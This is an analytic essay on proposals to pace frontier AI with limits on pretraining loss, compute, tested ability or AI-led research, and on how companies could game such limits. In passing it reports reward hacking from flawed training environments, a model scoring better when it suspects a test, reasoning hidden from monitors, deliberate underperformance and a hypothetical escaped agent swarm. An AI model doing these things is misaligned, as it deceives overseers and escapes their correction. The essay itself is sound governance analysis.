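In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out some of the largest recent gains.

To show this, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number.

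| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't account for advances outside pretraining, and he wants the limits to include other measurements. This answers the objection only if developers agree on which measurements to use. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, thinks today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. In Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity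 as a pacing proposal*, the group warns that such a system could probably build smarter ones despite the cap.

Kaplan also worries that if companies can't improve pretraining, they'll put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path" because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, says Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

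He supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. On the audit's scale, where lower scores mean better behavior, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67.

This is thin evidence for such an important claim, because it comes from only four models, all from one company. Kaplan also admits that Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to suspect a test, which could have improved its score. Stronger pretraining has a safety drawback too. OpenAI finds that as the loss falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so there is less for monitors to check. Kaplan replies that developers can build better monitors from the same stronger models. That may work, but OpenAI's monitors already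 had difficulty with Astra.

I would take the objection as a reason to limit both stages.

 It doesn't show that a limit on pretraining alone would be worse than having none.

### Why companies' losses can't be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss per token, or something close to it, on their own code, so the published losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.237 for Fable 5.2 don't mean that Fable is three times as good at predicting text.

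One problem with a limit on loss per token is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models have a loss of 0.19 per character on the same text. If the first company's tokens average four characters, its loss per token is 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. If the second company's tokens average three characters, its loss per token is 3 × 0.19 = 0.57. If the rule set a minimum loss of 0.70 per token, the first company could continue development, but the second would already have broken the rule. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so OpenAI's own measure would make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit.

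Dividing the loss by the number of characters easily fixes this part. The companies would also need to use the same text, because repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a company could otherwise train on it or filter its training data to suit it. It would also need access to each company's pretrained models, which customers never see.

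### How a company could hide a low loss

Under this kind of limit, a company that wanted to cheat would try to make its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but it gives Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite.

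An auditor would notice that, but a company could do the same thing more gently. Suppose one token makes up 1% of the test text, and the company trains the model to give it a probability of one in a million where it would otherwise have given 50%. The loss rises by

$$0.01 \times \left(\ln 10^{6} - \ln 2\right) \approx 0.13$$

A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then score 0.82, worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. The company could undo the damage with more training after the measurement.

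The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that gaming the limit costs a developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, he lists several ways to do it, such as changing how the training steps shrink at the end of a run or adding a second training goal. A company might make some of these changes for good reasons. If a developer starts training its model to predict several tokens at once, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the developer is gaming the limit or improving its methods.

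Larsen and colleagues propose that skilled auditors read the training code and data, and give suspicious models some extra training to reveal any hidden ability. Stein-Perlman considers loss very easy to game. Davidmanheim agrees that loss would be easy to sabotage deliberately, but thinks most other measures are even easier to game. Competent auditors would probably catch crude cheating, but without them the limit would depend on trusting developers to comply.

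### Progress that builds up behind a cap

A limit on models doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to train them. Suppose the companies stay at a loss of 0.73 for a year while their methods keep improving as fast as OpenAI's did after February 2026. When the limit ends, one training run could lower the loss to about 0.57. Safety researchers would then have to deal all at once with a fall that would have taken seven years at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

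The methods would probably improve more slowly than that, because researchers learn a lot from training frontier models. But even a smaller backlog would be dangerous if a company broke the agreement, or if somebody stole the methods and used them elsewhere.

Larsen and colleagues answer that nearly every way of slowing AI creates a backlog. For example, companies that move chips from capability research to safety can later move them back. They think a slowdown is worthwhile if the time gained outweighs the faster progress afterwards, and companies could relax the limit in small steps instead of removing it all at once. The group would much prefer a version that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

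They support even a simple rule that companies train no model with a lower loss for the next few months, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think other proposals would work better, but that companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one. Their main fear is that an incomplete limit might crowd out better measures, though they think it is more likely to encourage them. The White House accord of September gives some reason for less hope, since a weak agreement can let everyone say the problem is under control.

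### Kaplan's measures and Amodei's speed limits

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and track three more things. The first is a model's general ability after all training, measured with something like the Epoch index. The second is how well it can evade monitoring in tests. The third is how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Assessors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that the public never sees.

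This set covers the gap that let o3 through, and it is harder to game. A company that wants a low score for general ability has to weaken its product or lie about it. But Kaplan may be underrating a third option, telling the model to do badly on purpose, as OpenAI did with Astra.

If the companies set limits on four measures, they also need a rule for whether to stop when a model exceeds only one of them. The strictest rule would require them to stop when a model exceeds any limit. This would be the safest choice, but probably the hardest for four or five competitors to accept.

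A few days earlier, Amodei had set out a broader framework for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, assessors inside companies, pacing, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own successors, which then build theirs. In September he had described three steps towards pacing. Companies would first let assessors in, then democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally they would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

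One of his speed limits would be a waiting period. 机器之心 explains that after training a new internal model, a company would wait a number of days before using it for capability research, so that testers could examine it first. This limit is easy to understand, and an assessor inside the company could check it with a calendar and the computer logs. It would directly slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

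A ten-day waiting period before internal use of a new model probably wouldn't slow AI development by much. Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026. Waiting ten days each time would have added up to a month, but its researchers could have kept working with the previous model. The waiting period is therefore mainly useful for finding problems before the developer starts using a model. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

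### Counting computing, ability or AI-led research

Loss is one of several things that a shared limit could count. The table compares it with the main alternatives.

| Limit on | Can a company measure it? | Can outsiders compare companies? | How could a company get around it? | Could anyone verify it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Yes, before reinforcement learning | Only with a shared text and a loss per character | Make the pretrained model look worse | Only with access to the pretrained model |
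| Computing in one run | Yes, before the run starts | Yes | Use better methods, or split the work | Partly, from chips and electricity |
| Tested ability | Yes, with a margin of error | Yes, on the same tests | Test badly, or have the model hold back | For released models only |
| AI-led research | Roughly | Not yet | Keep a person in charge on paper | Hardly, without people inside |

Computing power looks like the easiest thing to limit and check, but it's becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that number in a single run. If he's right, a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run might not restrain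 any developer.

Smaller runs are also easier to hide. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months. At two kilowatts per chip, they would draw 20 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre.

Limiting all the computing a company uses for capability research would work better, because the limit would also cover experiments and reinforcement learning. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing to any limit on model capabilities, and Gan's model of a common rule on research computing also supports limiting computing. But someone would have to inspect what is running in the data centre to tell capability research from safety research or from serving customers.

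Tested ability is the measure closest to what people fear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the public version of the index, which puts models from different companies on one scale. Its scores are imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic's version has its own scale because it includes internal benchmarks. On that scale, Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. If the uncertainty is similar on both scales, it is about as large as the improvement from one leading model to the next, and a company near the limit could argue for a long time about whether its model had passed it.

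A limit on AI-led research would address the cause of the recent acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Using ratings from Claude models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

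Simpler measures can mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll, research staff estimated that using Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic suspected was also too high. If a company can't tell whether AI has made it three times or eight times as productive, it can't reliably obey a fivefold limit. It could also satisfy a limit on AI-led work by having a person approve every experiment without reading the plan.

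No single measure does well on all four questions. For an agreement between American companies that already host assessors, the most promising combination seems to be tested ability with loss as an early warning, since the assessors could run the tests and look for cheating. An agreement between countries would probably have to rely more on computing power, because chips and power stations are hard to hide and inspectors can count them.

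### Whether companies should set their own limits

The Rupture Brief objects that, as things stand, each company would score itself on its own private code. Companies also tend to favour measures that suit them. OpenAI proposed a measure that makes Anthropic look closer to the limit, and Anthropic, whose pretraining is going very well, replied that restricting pretraining could be dangerous. Both may be sincere, and both published data that their competitors can use, but the two companies shouldn't be the only ones choosing the limit.

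Karpf doubts that assessors would solve this. He thinks that without a law behind them, they would be less like bank examiners than like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved misleading accounts at the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's investors.

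Amodei proposes that governments make the arrangement compulsory for every frontier company. That wouldn't settle who pays the assessors, but a government could charge every developer a fee and hire the assessors itself.

There's a practical case for letting companies make the first proposal. Until November, outsiders couldn't have written a limit on pretraining loss, because no leading company had published its loss curve. A regulator could then adopt the companies' measure, set a stricter number and appoint its own judge.

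### Rivals and China

Each developer could promise to respect a limit only while its rivals do, and the promise would lapse if an assessor reported that one of them had crossed it. This would work only among companies that give assessors access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so and published their losses, and commentators have called on Google to publish its own.

China is the harder case. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the Chinese companies would catch up before the extra time was up.

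The Chinese companies might slow down too. They learn partly by studying what American companies publish and training on their models' answers, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. Amodei would also keep the export controls that restrict China's supply of advanced chips. But Stein-Perlman points out that the backlog of unused methods would be an obvious target for spies, and that a successful theft would probably end the pacing.

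China also has its own reasons to want a limit, since a swarm of agents that escaped from an American company could attack Chinese computers. Amodei welcomes the hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline falls far short of an inspection agreement, but it lets the two governments discuss what went wrong.

Outsiders can already test many of the best Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. If the developer also publishes the pretrained version, anyone can measure its loss on a shared text. But these checks come after the model has spread, and they don't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

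Governments have agreed on a numerical limit for a dangerous technology before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions with earthquake sensors, but the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others. American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, partly because they had calibrated their estimates on the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, with rules for on-site inspection.
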